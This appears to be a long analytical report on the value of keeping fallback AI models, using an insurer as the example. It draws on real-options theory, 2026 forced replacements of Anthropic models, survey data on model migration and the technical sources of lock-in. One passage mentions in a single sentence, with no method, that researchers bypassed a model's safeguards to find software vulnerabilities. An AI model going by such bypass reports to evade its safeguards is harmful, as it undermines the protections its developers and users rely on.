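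Martin and Brandão, in *Oversupply of Offshore Drilling Rigs and Optimal Strategy*, applied the model to a large drillship, using 2018 costs and market rates. The ship costs $125,000 a day to run and $15,000 a day to maintain when idle. Laying it up costs $2 million, reactivating it costs $60 million, and scrapping it brings in about $31 million. With these figures, the owner of a working ship should lay it up only if its daily revenue falls to about $69,000. The owner of an idle ship should reactivate it only once the rate reaches about $203,000.

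The market rate was about $114,000, less than the cost of running the ship. According to the model, an owner with a working ship should still keep it working, and an owner with an idle one should leave it idle. Economists call this dependence on the starting point hysteresis. It arises because every switch costs money and the owner may soon regret switching.

In the same model, scrapping the ship becomes a better choice than mothballing it if maintaining it while idle costs more than about $7 million a year (the model assumes $5.5 million), if reactivating it costs more than about $85 million, or if market volatility is below about 30 percent. Alizadeh, Strandenes and Thanopoulou (2017), in *Capacity adjustment decisions in the service industry under stochastic revenue*, explain that in a calm market the chance of a large recovery may be too small to justify the cost of waiting for it.

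Owners of idle ships and rigs also choose how ready to keep them. A warm-stacked rig keeps some of its crew. It costs more to hold than a cold-stacked rig, which has no crew, but less to return to work. Similarly, an insurer whose handlers settle real claims every week has a warm fallback, while one that keeps only the manuals, the data exports and a list of former handlers has a cold one.

Suppose cold upkeep costs the insurer $0.15 million a year instead of $0.5 million, but readiness falls to 0.6. The fallback also cuts the loss by $5 million instead of $10 million, because the insurer would need weeks to retrain people and reconnect the second model. The best choice then depends on how often triggers occur.

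| Average time between triggers | Yearly gain, full upkeep | Yearly gain, reduced upkeep | Yearly gain, none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $0.30 million | $0.15 million | 0 |
| 16 years | 0 | $0.04 million | 0 |
| 25 years | −$0.18 million | −$0.03 million | 0 |

Reduced upkeep is the best choice only if triggers come between about once every 14 years and once every 20 years. If the insurer needed still longer to rebuild, so that a cold fallback saved only $3 million, reduced upkeep would never be the best choice, because full upkeep would pay more at any trigger rate high enough for reduced upkeep to pay. A cheap fallback that takes months to revive may be worth less than either alternative, even if it looks like a prudent compromise in a budget.

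The time needed to rebuild also affects when to give up. In *Entry, Exit and Scrapping Decisions with Investment Lags*, Sødal (2001) considers a firm whose production costs are 1 a year and whose prices are fairly volatile. The firm should leave the market when its yearly revenue falls to 0.68 if it could return at once, but hold on until revenue falls to 0.55 if returning would take six years. An insurer that would need two years to hire and train new claims handlers has the same reason to tolerate a poor return on its current ones.

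Real managers seem to behave roughly as these models predict. In *When are real options exercised?*, Moel and Tufano (1999) followed 285 North American gold mines from 1988 to 1997. Idle mines need upkeep too. Their waste ponds, for instance, may need a constant supply of water to keep toxic dust from blowing away. As the gold price fell from about $470 to $330 an ounce, the share of mines closed for economic reasons rose from 4 to 16 percent, and few of them reopened when the price partly recovered. Open mines were also more likely to stay open when the price was more volatile, whereas a manager relying on NPV alone would have ignored volatility.

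Over the decade, 213 of the mines closed at least once, and only 26 of those reopened. Some had run out of gold, and the price fell again at the end of the period, so the figures don't prove that keeping idle mines was a waste. But the low rate of reopening is relevant to anyone planning to stop keeping a fallback ready for use.

### When the option should lapse

An organization should let the option lapse when its upkeep costs more than the option is worth. This is probably true for most of the AI tools a company uses. If losing the system that drafts the insurer's newsletter would cost $50,000, a fallback with the same readiness and trigger rate would save at most $4,000 a year, and a single rehearsal could cost that much.

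Letting the option lapse can also be right for an important system. The insurer may be about to stop selling the policies the system handles. Another vendor may be able to take over within days without preparation, in which case *D* is small. Or the fallback may be so unreliable that the insurer could not raise its readiness above one half without spending far more. In that case, the money might be better spent making the incumbent less likely to fail.

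The calculation covers only the losses that the insurer would bear. Letting the option lapse can be right for the insurer's owners but wrong for everyone else if policyholders would wait months for their money, or if the insurer would go bankrupt before paying for all the damage.

The insurer also shouldn't give up the option as soon as the yearly gain turns slightly negative, because it may soon learn more. Suppose it thinks triggers are equally likely to come once in ten years or once in 50, and a court case will settle which within a year. The average rate is 0.06 a year, so the option saves an average of $0.48 million a year and costs $0.5 million. On these figures alone, the finance director would be right to cut it.

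But if the higher rate turns out to be correct, the arrangement will be worth $1.67 million. Rebuilding it would cost more than that, say $2 million, so an insurer that lets it lapse now will never rebuild it. Keeping it for another year costs on average $0.02 million more than it saves, and gives the insurer a roughly even chance of holding something worth $1.67 million. After discounting, and allowing for the chance that a trigger comes first, waiting is worth about $0.7 million. The drillship owner keeps running at a loss for the same reason.

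### How far to trust the numbers

Heinrich, Müller and colleagues (2015), in *Towards a Well-Founded Valuation of Managerial Flexibilities in IT Investment Projects*, report that companies rarely use the pricing models that IT researchers borrowed from finance, because managers think investment projects are far more complex than financial options. The review compares four assumptions of the Black-Scholes formula with what is known about IT projects and finds problems with all four.

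The formula assumes that a project's value can grow without limit. But many IT projects pay off by cutting costs, and an AI system cannot save the insurer more than the insurer spends on handling claims. Heinrich and colleagues conclude that the formula can overvalue an option, especially a long-lived one. The formula also assumes a fixed expiry date and a known cost of using the option, although labor and requirements change. Margrabe's formula relaxes only the assumption about cost. Heinrich and colleagues examined 42 articles that altered at least one of the four assumptions and found none that dealt with all four.

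The remaining assumption is that the project has a traded twin, and Borison doubted that most corporate investments have one. Without a twin, nobody can hedge the risk, so the option has no single correct price, and its value depends on how much risk the owner is willing to bear. Heinrich and colleagues expect this to make cautious managers value an option less. That makes sense for an option to expand, which adds risk. But a replacement option pays out when things have gone badly, so a cautious insurer should value it at more than the average saving, as a homeowner does with fire insurance.

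The insurer can avoid much of this criticism by not using those formulas. Pindyck shows that dynamic programming can also produce investment rules. It works backward from the last decision to the first and doesn't need a traded asset, but someone has to choose a discount rate. *Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model* (2026) argues that an ordinary cash-flow forecast comes close to real-options analysis once it has enough scenarios, each with its own probability and decision points. Boyer and Gravel object that such decision trees soon become unmanageable as the branches multiply. That may be true for a company planning a fiber-optic network, but the insurer has perhaps a dozen branches that matter.

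Every pricing method depends on a guess about the trigger rate. Suppose the insurer has used AI for five years without a forced replacement. The chance of this is 61 percent if triggers come once in ten years on average, and 73 percent if they come once in 16 years. The insurer can therefore learn almost nothing from those five years about which side of the break-even point it is on. Even if triggers came once every two years, it would still have about an 8 percent chance of seeing none in five years. The insurer has to learn from other organizations' replacements, which involved different systems and different contracts.

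A value of $1.67 million is therefore far too precise. If λ could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.2, readiness from 0.5 to 0.9, and the saving from $6 million to $12 million, the yearly result could range from a loss of $0.35 million to a gain of $1.66 million. A manager can justify either keeping or cutting the fallback by choosing figures within these ranges.

Break-even figures are harder to abuse because they don't require an estimate of the most doubtful number, the average gap between triggers. The next table shows the longest average gap at which upkeep of $0.5 million a year still pays for itself.

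| Readiness | Fallback saves $5 million | Fallback saves $10 million | Fallback saves $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 0.8 | 8 years | 16 years | 32 years |

If the finance director expects a trigger every 30 years and the head of claims expects one every five, they will disagree about what the option is worth. But if they agree that the fallback would probably work, and would save at least $20 million if the system were lost, they should both want to keep it. If it would save only $10 million, they at least know that they need a better estimate of how often a trigger will occur.

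Some writers on AI do not calculate the option's value. Tran uses "retained option value" to mean whether an institution that has committed to a technology still has a workable alternative, given its equipment, contracts and staff. Tran also finds that published national indicators on AI largely do not measure whether exit is workable. Heinrich and colleagues, by contrast, want more accurate valuations and are impatient with research that offers only a way of thinking.

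For AI replacement, Tran's looser use of the theory is the better one at present. The inputs are too uncertain to support a price, and a manager can apply most of the theory without one. The manager can test whether the fallback shares the incumbent's faults, count the upkeep only once, and be slow to give up anything that would take years to rebuild. An insurer cannot use the looser approach to judge whether $0.5 million a year is too much, but the break-even table is enough for that.

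## How often are AI systems replaced under pressure, and at what cost?

The insurer has never had to replace its AI system, so it has to estimate the trigger rate and the exercise cost from organizations that have. In 2026, two US government orders publicly forced such replacements. One required the Pentagon to remove Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, from its classified systems, which took about seven months. The other, in June, led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer the same day, and they came back within three weeks. Companies also replace models without news coverage, and the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed them about this in October.

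### Seven months to remove Claude

Claude was the first advanced AI model that the US military used for classified work. Analysts used it to sort satellite images and drone footage and to help identify possible targets. They accessed it through the Maven Smart System, a command platform that the data company Palantir owns and licenses to the military (Toh and Mullins, 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*).

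In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was labeling the company a supply-chain risk, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon sent Anthropic formal notice the following week.

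The Pentagon had about six months, until the end of August, to finish, but Hegseth told its contractors in his post to stop doing business with Anthropic immediately. Ten companies backed by one investor, J2 Ventures, soon stopped using Claude for defense work and began looking for a replacement, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

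The Pentagon had no fallback ready for the classified work. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT were available on its unclassified systems, and it was still discussing wider access, according to Executive Gov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic's Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks, Scientific American reported, but replacing Anthropic's products took longer. On March 17, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in the war with Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In June, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace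 Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

The Pentagon missed the August deadline. On September 10, Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 percent of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). On October 5, 220 days after Trump's order and more than a month after the deadline, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (reprinted in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). Nobody had explained the delay, according to Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026).

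Accounts conflict about the hardest part of the job. Michael said in September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". But several people told the BBC that the military was still using Claude for intelligence work in early October, including in operations against Iran. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese site Newtalk, repeats their account, along with a former defense official's remark that such tools are not plug-and-play and would be painful to remove.

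Both accounts could be true if the last tenth of the work included intelligence analysis outside Maven, or if some units kept older tools after Maven's main functions had moved. Michael had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic, so he had a reason to make the departure sound easy. The BBC's sources were unnamed, so their account is hard to check. Moving the most deeply integrated system may therefore have taken between a few months and seven months, and an organization using Maven as a benchmark should use the whole range.

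It is also hard to tell how well the replacements work. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. Some of that preference may come from comparing new models with an older one. Toh and Mullins wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, but the reports they cite about its trouble removing Claude are from March.

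One official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official was describing GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform, and blamed its restrictions. Users could not build agents on it or connect it to their email. A better model behind the same restrictions would probably not have closed much of the gap, so the ban probably caused little of it.

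Michael conceded one mistake, that "the Pentagon was solely reliant on one model". In Michael's view, this would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because the model might have fallen behind its rivals. That is an argument for being able to choose a replacement, and the Pentagon learned how much it lacked this ability only when it was forced to replace the model.

The slow migration did less harm than it could have, because the military kept using Claude during it. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) described reports of Claude's use in the war within a week of Trump's order. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also promised to help with a smooth transition. A bankrupt supplier could not have offered the extra months or the help. Seven months is therefore how long a large organization needed to migrate under fairly gentle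 conditions, with the old system still running.

Anthropic challenged the designation, but anyone who had to migrate by the deadline could not wait for the ruling. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the court ruled 2-1 for the Pentagon on September 25, almost a month after the migration was due to end. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. The Pentagon was therefore defending a forced replacement partly as a way to avoid having to replace a model that shut down during an operation, which would be worse.

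### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released two models on June 9, 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was for a small group of partners who used it to defend software against attack. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a US government order to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling both models for all customers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time and that the order allowed no time to build one.

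A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

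No customer could have foreseen this trigger by following the usual channels for new regulation. The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggests it probably rested on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs an export license. The department had used this power fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China, but never so broadly. S&P Global (2026) reported that a senior Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to.

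Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on July 1. For customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, Anthropic could promise only that access would return as soon as possible.

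Fable 5 was also slightly different when it returned. The new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A company that had tested its software on Fable 5 in June would have been wise to test it again in July.

The disruption was probably minor for most customers because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. Few could have built anything important on it, and the models they had used the week before still worked. A user commenting on the simonw newsletter quoted the notice that replaced it, which recommended Opus 4.8 or another available model. The user had been "on a roll" and was annoyed, but could keep working by picking another model from a menu. The same order six months later could have stopped applications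 that companies had spent those months adapting to Fable 5.

The short suspension also shows why the speed of a fallback matters. A customer that began a month-long migration on June 12 would have finished after Fable 5 was back and paid for a replacement it no longer needed. One that could move to Opus 4.8 in a day would have avoided losing more than two weeks of work. But nobody knew then how long the suspension would last, so a customer without a quick fallback had to choose between an expensive migration and an open-ended wait.

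An organization would also have needed a different fallback for each of the two government orders. Another Claude model was a good fallback when Fable 5 disappeared, but it would have been useless to the Pentagon, which had to give up all Claude models. A rival company's newest model would have helped the Pentagon, but it might not have helped in June if the government had applied the same standard to the whole industry. Anthropic said that doing so would "essentially halt all new model deployments". To be covered in both situations, an organization would need access to an established model from another company, even if it is less capable than the latest ones.

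William Reinsch, a former under secretary of commerce for export administration, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that overly strict export controls push buyers toward other suppliers. He says they also encourage other countries to develop their own technology, which may be worse but is "better than nothing". His earlier examples are night-vision equipment, communications satellites, encryption and semiconductors.

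If Reinsch is right, the June order kept doing harm after the models came back. Foreign customers learned that the US government could cut them off overnight, and some may now replace a system that works well. Reinsch gives no figures on how many AI customers have done so. On this argument, foreign buyers also have a stronger reason than American buyers to pay for a fallback, since the order targeted them and affected Americans only because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones.

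### What an ordinary replacement takes

Most companies that replace a model do it without a government order. In October 2026, VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of those surveyed, 47 percent said their company had replaced the model in a production system in the past 12 months while keeping the application around it (Marshall, 2026, *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*). The next table shows how much engineering work these companies needed beyond changing the model itself.

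| Extra engineering work | Share of companies that replaced a model |
|---|---|
| Almost none | 13% |
| Other answers short of a few weeks | 17% |
| A few weeks, up to a month | 34% |
| More than a month | 36% |

The replacement performed at least as well as the old model for 55 percent of these companies. For the other 45 percent, performance fell and they had to rework the application, or they went back to the original model.

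Replacing a model takes work partly because engineers have tailored prompts, tools and tests to the old one. They also have to repeat any fine-tuning. PayPal's head of AI product, Ren Zhang, told VentureBeat that this was part of the reason the company decided to do less fine-tuning. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the software company Box, said that executives often assume a newer model will give better results, and that it often doesn't.

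Individuals using a chatbot avoid most of this work because they can ask their question in another company's app and go back if the answer is bad. A business that serves customers through a model has to check that a replacement will answer thousands of questions well, because it won't read the answers itself. It would therefore have been reckless for the insurer to just pick another model from the menu, as the Fable 5 user did. Similarly, Sudhanshu Bist, who runs platform engineering at the freelance marketplace Upwork, would let one model finish another's work in a coding challenge, but in a production system would "probably stick to the existing model".

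The survey percentages are imprecise. VentureBeat's respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical. VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* reports that its June survey on the same subject had only 101 respondents, and advises reading some of the findings as directional. If the October survey was about the same size, about 47 respondents worked at companies that had replaced a model. The figure of 70 percent needing at least a few weeks would then have a margin of error of about 13 points either way, even with a random sample.

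A bigger difficulty for the insurer is that VentureBeat did not ask why companies had replaced their models. Many probably wanted better results or lower prices. Companies that expected a difficult switch could keep the model they had, so easy replacements are probably more common in the survey than they would be among replacements forced by bans or supplier failures. A forced replacement might therefore take longer than those in the survey. But a company in an emergency can assign its best engineers to the job and accept worse results for a while.

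The survey also makes the insurer's readiness figure of 0.8 look optimistic. When companies replaced a model, the new one, presumably chosen with some care, matched the old one without a setback only 55 percent of the time. A drop in performance is not the same as failure, but some of these companies could go back to their old model, and a company forced off its model can't. With readiness of 0.55, and the other figures from the pricing example unchanged, the fallback would save $0.55 million a year on average and cost $0.5 million, so the gain would shrink from $0.3 million to $0.05 million.

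### Why these cases do not give a rate

The forced replacements of 2026 do not show that such replacements are now common for every company. The insurer probably faced none that year. It is not a defense contractor, so the Pentagon's ban did not apply to it, and it would have lost its claims system in June only if it had moved to Fable 5 within three days of the release.

The two orders may not be independent. Both came from the same administration and hit the same company within four months, and Just Security notes that some people suspected the government of singling Anthropic out. If one quarrel caused both, a customer of another supplier should count them as one event that happened to a different supplier. The ten companies in J2 Ventures' portfolio that dropped Claude all did so because of the same order, so they are not ten separate pieces of evidence about how often suppliers fail.

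A single program with a longer history avoids some of these problems. In 2017, the Pentagon launched Project Maven, which led to the Maven Smart System. Toh and Mullins recount that Google, the project's main industry partner, withdrew in 2018 after thousands of employees protested, and that Palantir quickly took over the contract. Counting the loss of Claude, the program has had to replace a major AI supplier twice in nine years, or about once every four and a half years.

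Two events are too few to estimate a rate precisely, however. If such losses arrive at random, the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about once in 37 years to once in 15 months, and the insurer's break-even point of once in 16 years is well inside it. Maven is also a poor stand-in for an insurer because it uses AI to help choose targets in war. And its history was looked up only because it had just lost a supplier. A fair estimate would also count the thousands of organizations that have used the same AI supplier for years without trouble, which don't appear in any list of cases.

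The survey at least includes companies that did not replace anything. If replacements happen at random and at the same rate at every company, a rate of about 0.63 a year, or one every 19 months, would lead 47 percent of companies to report at least one in a year. The insurer needs to count only forced replacements. If a quarter of replacements were forced, the average company would face one about every six years. If a tenth were forced, it would face one every 16 years, which is the rate at which the insurer's decision changes.

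Those are also rates per company, while the insurer wants the rate for one system. A company that runs five AI systems and replaces the model in only one still answers yes. If five systems per company were typical and a tenth of the replacements were forced, a given system would face a forced replacement about once in 80 years. The same survey answer could therefore mean that a fallback easily pays for itself or that it wastes money.

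Separating the events that can force a replacement by type helps more than searching for a better overall rate. AI companies retire old models, so anyone who stays with one long enough will have to replace it, usually with some warning. Outages come without warning but end by themselves. A ban or a supplier's collapse is rarer and may be permanent. These events differ in how often they happen, how much a fallback saves and how ready it is. For example, a fallback that takes two weeks to start is useful when a model retires, but not during an outage that lasts an afternoon.

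The next table uses invented figures to show how these add up for the insurer.

| Trigger | Frequency | Readiness | Saving if the fallback works | Average saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or collapse of the supplier | Once in 25 years | 0.8 | $10 million | $0.32 million |
| Retirement of the model | Once in 2 years | 0.95 | $0.3 million | $0.14 million |
| Outage of half a day | Twice a year | 0.5 | $20,000 | $0.02 million |

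The total is about $0.48 million a year, just below the $0.5 million upkeep. If the insurer counted only bans and collapses at this rate, the fallback would lose $0.18 million a year. Counting the milder triggers as well cuts the loss to about $0.02 million, so an insurer that treats its fallback only as protection against disaster will undervalue it.

The milder triggers are also much easier to estimate. The insurer can look up its supplier's retirement dates and past outages, and it can learn what a migration costs by doing one. After two or three, it would have its own figures for the engineering time and for how often the new model performed worse than expected. It would still have to guess how often bans happen. A survey could narrow that guess by asking companies how many AI systems they run, how long they have run each one, and why they replaced any.

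## What keeps a fallback model and a migration path usable?

Many companies reach AI models through a gateway, software that sits between their applications and the model providers. With a gateway, an engineer can change models by editing one line of code. Yet most of the companies in Marshall's survey that replaced a model needed weeks of extra work. The gateway only changes where a request goes. The insurer's engineers had designed both the request and the software that uses the answer around the old model.

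### What ties an application to one model

The most visible tie to a particular model is the prompt, the written instructions sent to the model with each claim. Moving a prompt to another model can cause less trouble than expected, even though engineers often add instructions one at a time to stop a particular model from making a particular mistake. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a migration at Verint, where Casey, Roberts and colleagues work. Verint's customer-service software answers questions in 5.3 million chats a month, and the team had to replace Claude 3 Haiku because it was about to be retired. They rewrote the prompt for one candidate, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, by hand and with two automatic tools, but none of the new prompts was clearly better than the old one.

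The format of the answers caused more trouble, because Verint's software needs XML, a structured form of text that other programs can read. Two of OpenAI's open models could not produce it consistently, so the team dropped both. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had a similar problem until the team added examples to the prompt.

Tool definitions can cause the same kind of failure. They describe the programs a model may call, such as one that looks up a policy or issues a payment, and the information each program needs. If a new model fills in a field differently, the insurer could pay the wrong amount even though the model interpreted the claim correctly.

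Prompts and tool definitions are part of the harness, the code that wraps a model, gives it instructions and controls which tools it can call. Ben Kus of Box told Marshall that results now vary more with the harness than with the choice among leading models, so Box tests models and harnesses together. A model that tops a public leaderboard may do badly in the insurer's harness, and the insurer may need a second harness for its second model to work well.

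*Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026) compares this to an older kind of lock-in. Any database can run SQL, the standard language for queries, but Oracle also offered its own extension, PL/SQL. Customers spent decades writing business rules in PL/SQL, and leaving Oracle meant rewriting them all.

Fine-tuning ties a company more tightly to a model, because the extra training does not carry over to the next one. PayPal fine-tuned a small, fast model for an agent that helps shoppers find and buy products. Accuracy improved in internal testing, but not enough. Fine-tuning also takes a specialist team, which was another reason PayPal decided to do less of it.

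Whether fine-tuning pays depends on how long the model will last. Suppose fine-tuning saves the insurer $200,000 a year but adds $300,000 to the cost of each replacement. It pays if the insurer replaces the model every two years, but not if it does so every year. Casey and colleagues say that Verint has been forced to migrate roughly every 12 months.

Stored context is easier to overlook. An agent that follows a claim for weeks needs a memory, and many systems index that memory with embeddings, lists of numbers that place passages with similar meanings close together. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) examined a switch between two versions of an embedding model. Both produce lists of 1,024 numbers, so old and new entries can share an index without an error message, even if the two versions place the same passage differently. *MIGRO* (2026), which describes a memory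 system designed to move between models, also warns that matching list lengths is not enough. The insurer should keep the original text so it can rebuild the index.

Moving the memory intact doesn't guarantee the same behavior either. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) gave three models the same stored state and measured how often each followed its rules under pressure. The rate differed by 3.3 percentage points between GLM and Gemma and by 2.5 points between Gemma and DeepSeek, but not significantly between GLM and DeepSeek. If 10,000 of the insurer's claims a year involved that kind of pressure, a 3.3-point drop would mean 330 more broken rules.

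### What the upkeep pays for

The next table uses invented figures to divide the insurer's $0.5 million of yearly upkeep. Half goes to the technical measures and half to the claims handlers.

| Measure | Yearly cost | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that work on any model | $40,000 | Evidence that a replacement settles claims correctly |
| A small share of live claims on the second model | $90,000 | A connection that works today |
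| Exportable data and logs | $30,000 | The material to rebuild prompts, memory and fine-tuning |
| Contract rights to notice and continued access | $40,000 | Time to migrate |
| Timed switching drills | $50,000 | Measured switching times, and a list of faults to fix |
| Claims handlers | $250,000 | People who can judge the results and take hard cases |

A test written around the old model's habits, such as its usual wording, will reject good answers from a new one. A model-independent test checks whether the settlement is right, but someone has to decide what "right" means. At Verint, three assessors graded 146 answers together, and Casey and colleagues then checked automatic graders against those judgments. On Verint's own questions, a widely used grader passed about 69 percent of the wrong answers, and the team's best grader passed about 38 percent. These rates are uncertain because the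 sample included few wrong answers, but the team could allow for the graders' errors when comparing models.

Human grading is likely to be the main expense. If two handlers each grade 500 old claims, at 20 minutes per claim and $60 an hour, the insurer pays $20,000, though it can reuse the results for every later model. Running the models is cheap by comparison. Chen's reported experiments, which covered up to 67 models, cost about $270.

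An automatic grader can become unavailable at the same time as the model it is meant to help replace. Verint's graders ran on Claude 4 Sonnet, which is fine for replacing one retired Claude model, but a company that lost every Claude model at once, as the Pentagon did, would lose its grader too. A grader can also make the same mistakes it is supposed to catch. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models used as judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider, because a judge marks a wrong answer correct when it matches its own.

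The tests also help when the insurer replaces a model by choice. Chen compared a buyer who kept the best model of 2024 with one who adopted each new leader until early 2026. The second buyer ended up 33 percentage points more accurate on a hard benchmark but only 1 point more accurate on an easy one. The comparison covers only one history of releases, but it suggests that the insurer needs to find out how hard its claims are before paying to adopt each new leading model.

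Sending live work to the second model exposes problems that tests on stored claims would miss, such as expired passwords and changed interfaces. If the insurer handles 100,000 claims a year and sends 2 percent to the second model, it gets 2,000 real results, enough to measure an error rate of 3 percent to within about three-quarters of a percentage point. These results don't show whether the second supplier could take 50 times as many claims on the day the incumbent fails, so the insurer also needs reserved capacity or a test at full volume.

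A company can have several suppliers and still have no fallback. Messer reports that the share of enterprises using at least three model families rose from 68 to 81 percent, but a company that uses one family for claims, another for programming and a third for email may have no tested substitute for any of them.

The consultancy BCG advises companies to write contracts that require open standards such as the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools and data. These standards make it easier to connect a new model, but the insurer still needs its own copies of past claims, prompts, training examples and the corrections its handlers made. Storing these copies is cheap, but protecting the customers' medical and financial details in them costs more.

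Contract rights can give the insurer time to migrate. If migration takes two months, the insurer can run both models side by side with six months' notice, but not with two weeks'. A supplier's promise of continued access helps with an ordinary retirement, but the supplier cannot keep that promise if a government orders the model shut down, and may not be able to keep it if the supplier goes bankrupt.

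In a drill, the insurer cuts the incumbent off from real claims for a day, then measures how long the fallback takes to start and how many claims it gets wrong. Drills are useful mainly because they expose faults that the insurer can then fix. They are poor proof of readiness. A fallback with only a 47 percent chance of passing each drill would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing four in a row, and the insurer would need 14 straight passes to rule out a chance below 80 percent with the same confidence.

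### Preserved models that customers cannot use

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It still retires models, explaining that the cost and complexity of keeping them available grow roughly in proportion to their number (quoted by the blogger haggstrom in *On model weight preservation*). Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full retirement process, on January 5, 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

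Anthropic's commitment to preserve model weights gives customers no right to run a preserved model. Anthropic decides whether to offer access, and thezvi notes in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the company was only exploring ways to offer it once costs had fallen. The commitment also lasts only as long as the company, so it would not help customers if Anthropic collapsed.

An insurer that wants to be sure it can keep running an old model has to hold the weights itself. It can do this with an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for download. The version it tested then stays the same for as long as the insurer wants. BCG warns that this creates other dependencies, on the particular version, the tuning process, the hardware and the team that operates the model.

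### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

Shelby combines the three classes of dependency (substitutable, degradable and irreducible) with the importance of the service, and assigns each dependency to a tier.

| Tier | Importance of the AI to the service | If the firm lost the AI | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | No workable fallback | Get assurances from the provider, plan an exit, inform the board and try to create a substitute |
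| 2 | High | Another model, or a reduced or manual service | Set limits for running without the AI, and rehearse |
| 3 | Low | No workable fallback | Contain it, and watch for growing importance |
| 4 | Low | Another model | Ordinary monitoring |

The insurer's claims system belongs in tier 2 only while its fallback is usable. Shelby counts a human fallback as a control only if the firm staffs it, the staff can still do the work without AI, and they practice often enough. If the firm has let the manual process decay, Shelby calls the fallback "fictional" and treats the dependency as irreducible, whatever the firm has recorded in its register.

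A simpler program can also keep a system out of tier 1. In one of Shelby's examples, a firm replaces the fixed rules that screened its payments with a machine-learning model. The firm still has a fallback if it keeps the rules up to date, but not if it scraps them. The insurer could similarly maintain a set of rules for small, routine claims.

Shelby's examples are invented, and the paper has no data on how often untested fallbacks fail, but Verint's experience provides some. Eleven models passed its checks on things like cost, privacy and licensing, so any of them could have been listed in a plan as the fallback. The two OpenAI models then failed because of the format of their answers, three others did not reliably match the old model's accuracy, and one was too slow, which left five. In an emergency Verint might have accepted a slower or slightly worse model, but not one whose answers its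 software couldn't read.

Shelby's rule is still too strict for deciding what a fallback is worth. A plan with a 10 percent chance of saving $3 million would be worth $30,000 a year to an insurer that faces a trigger every ten years. But it is a good rule for a register, because a manager who sees "fallback: yes" will probably assume the odds are much better than 10 percent.

### Two models, one cause of failure

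On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. Outages are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down at once. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, reported an outage at its Memphis computing center. Public information did not confirm a common cause.

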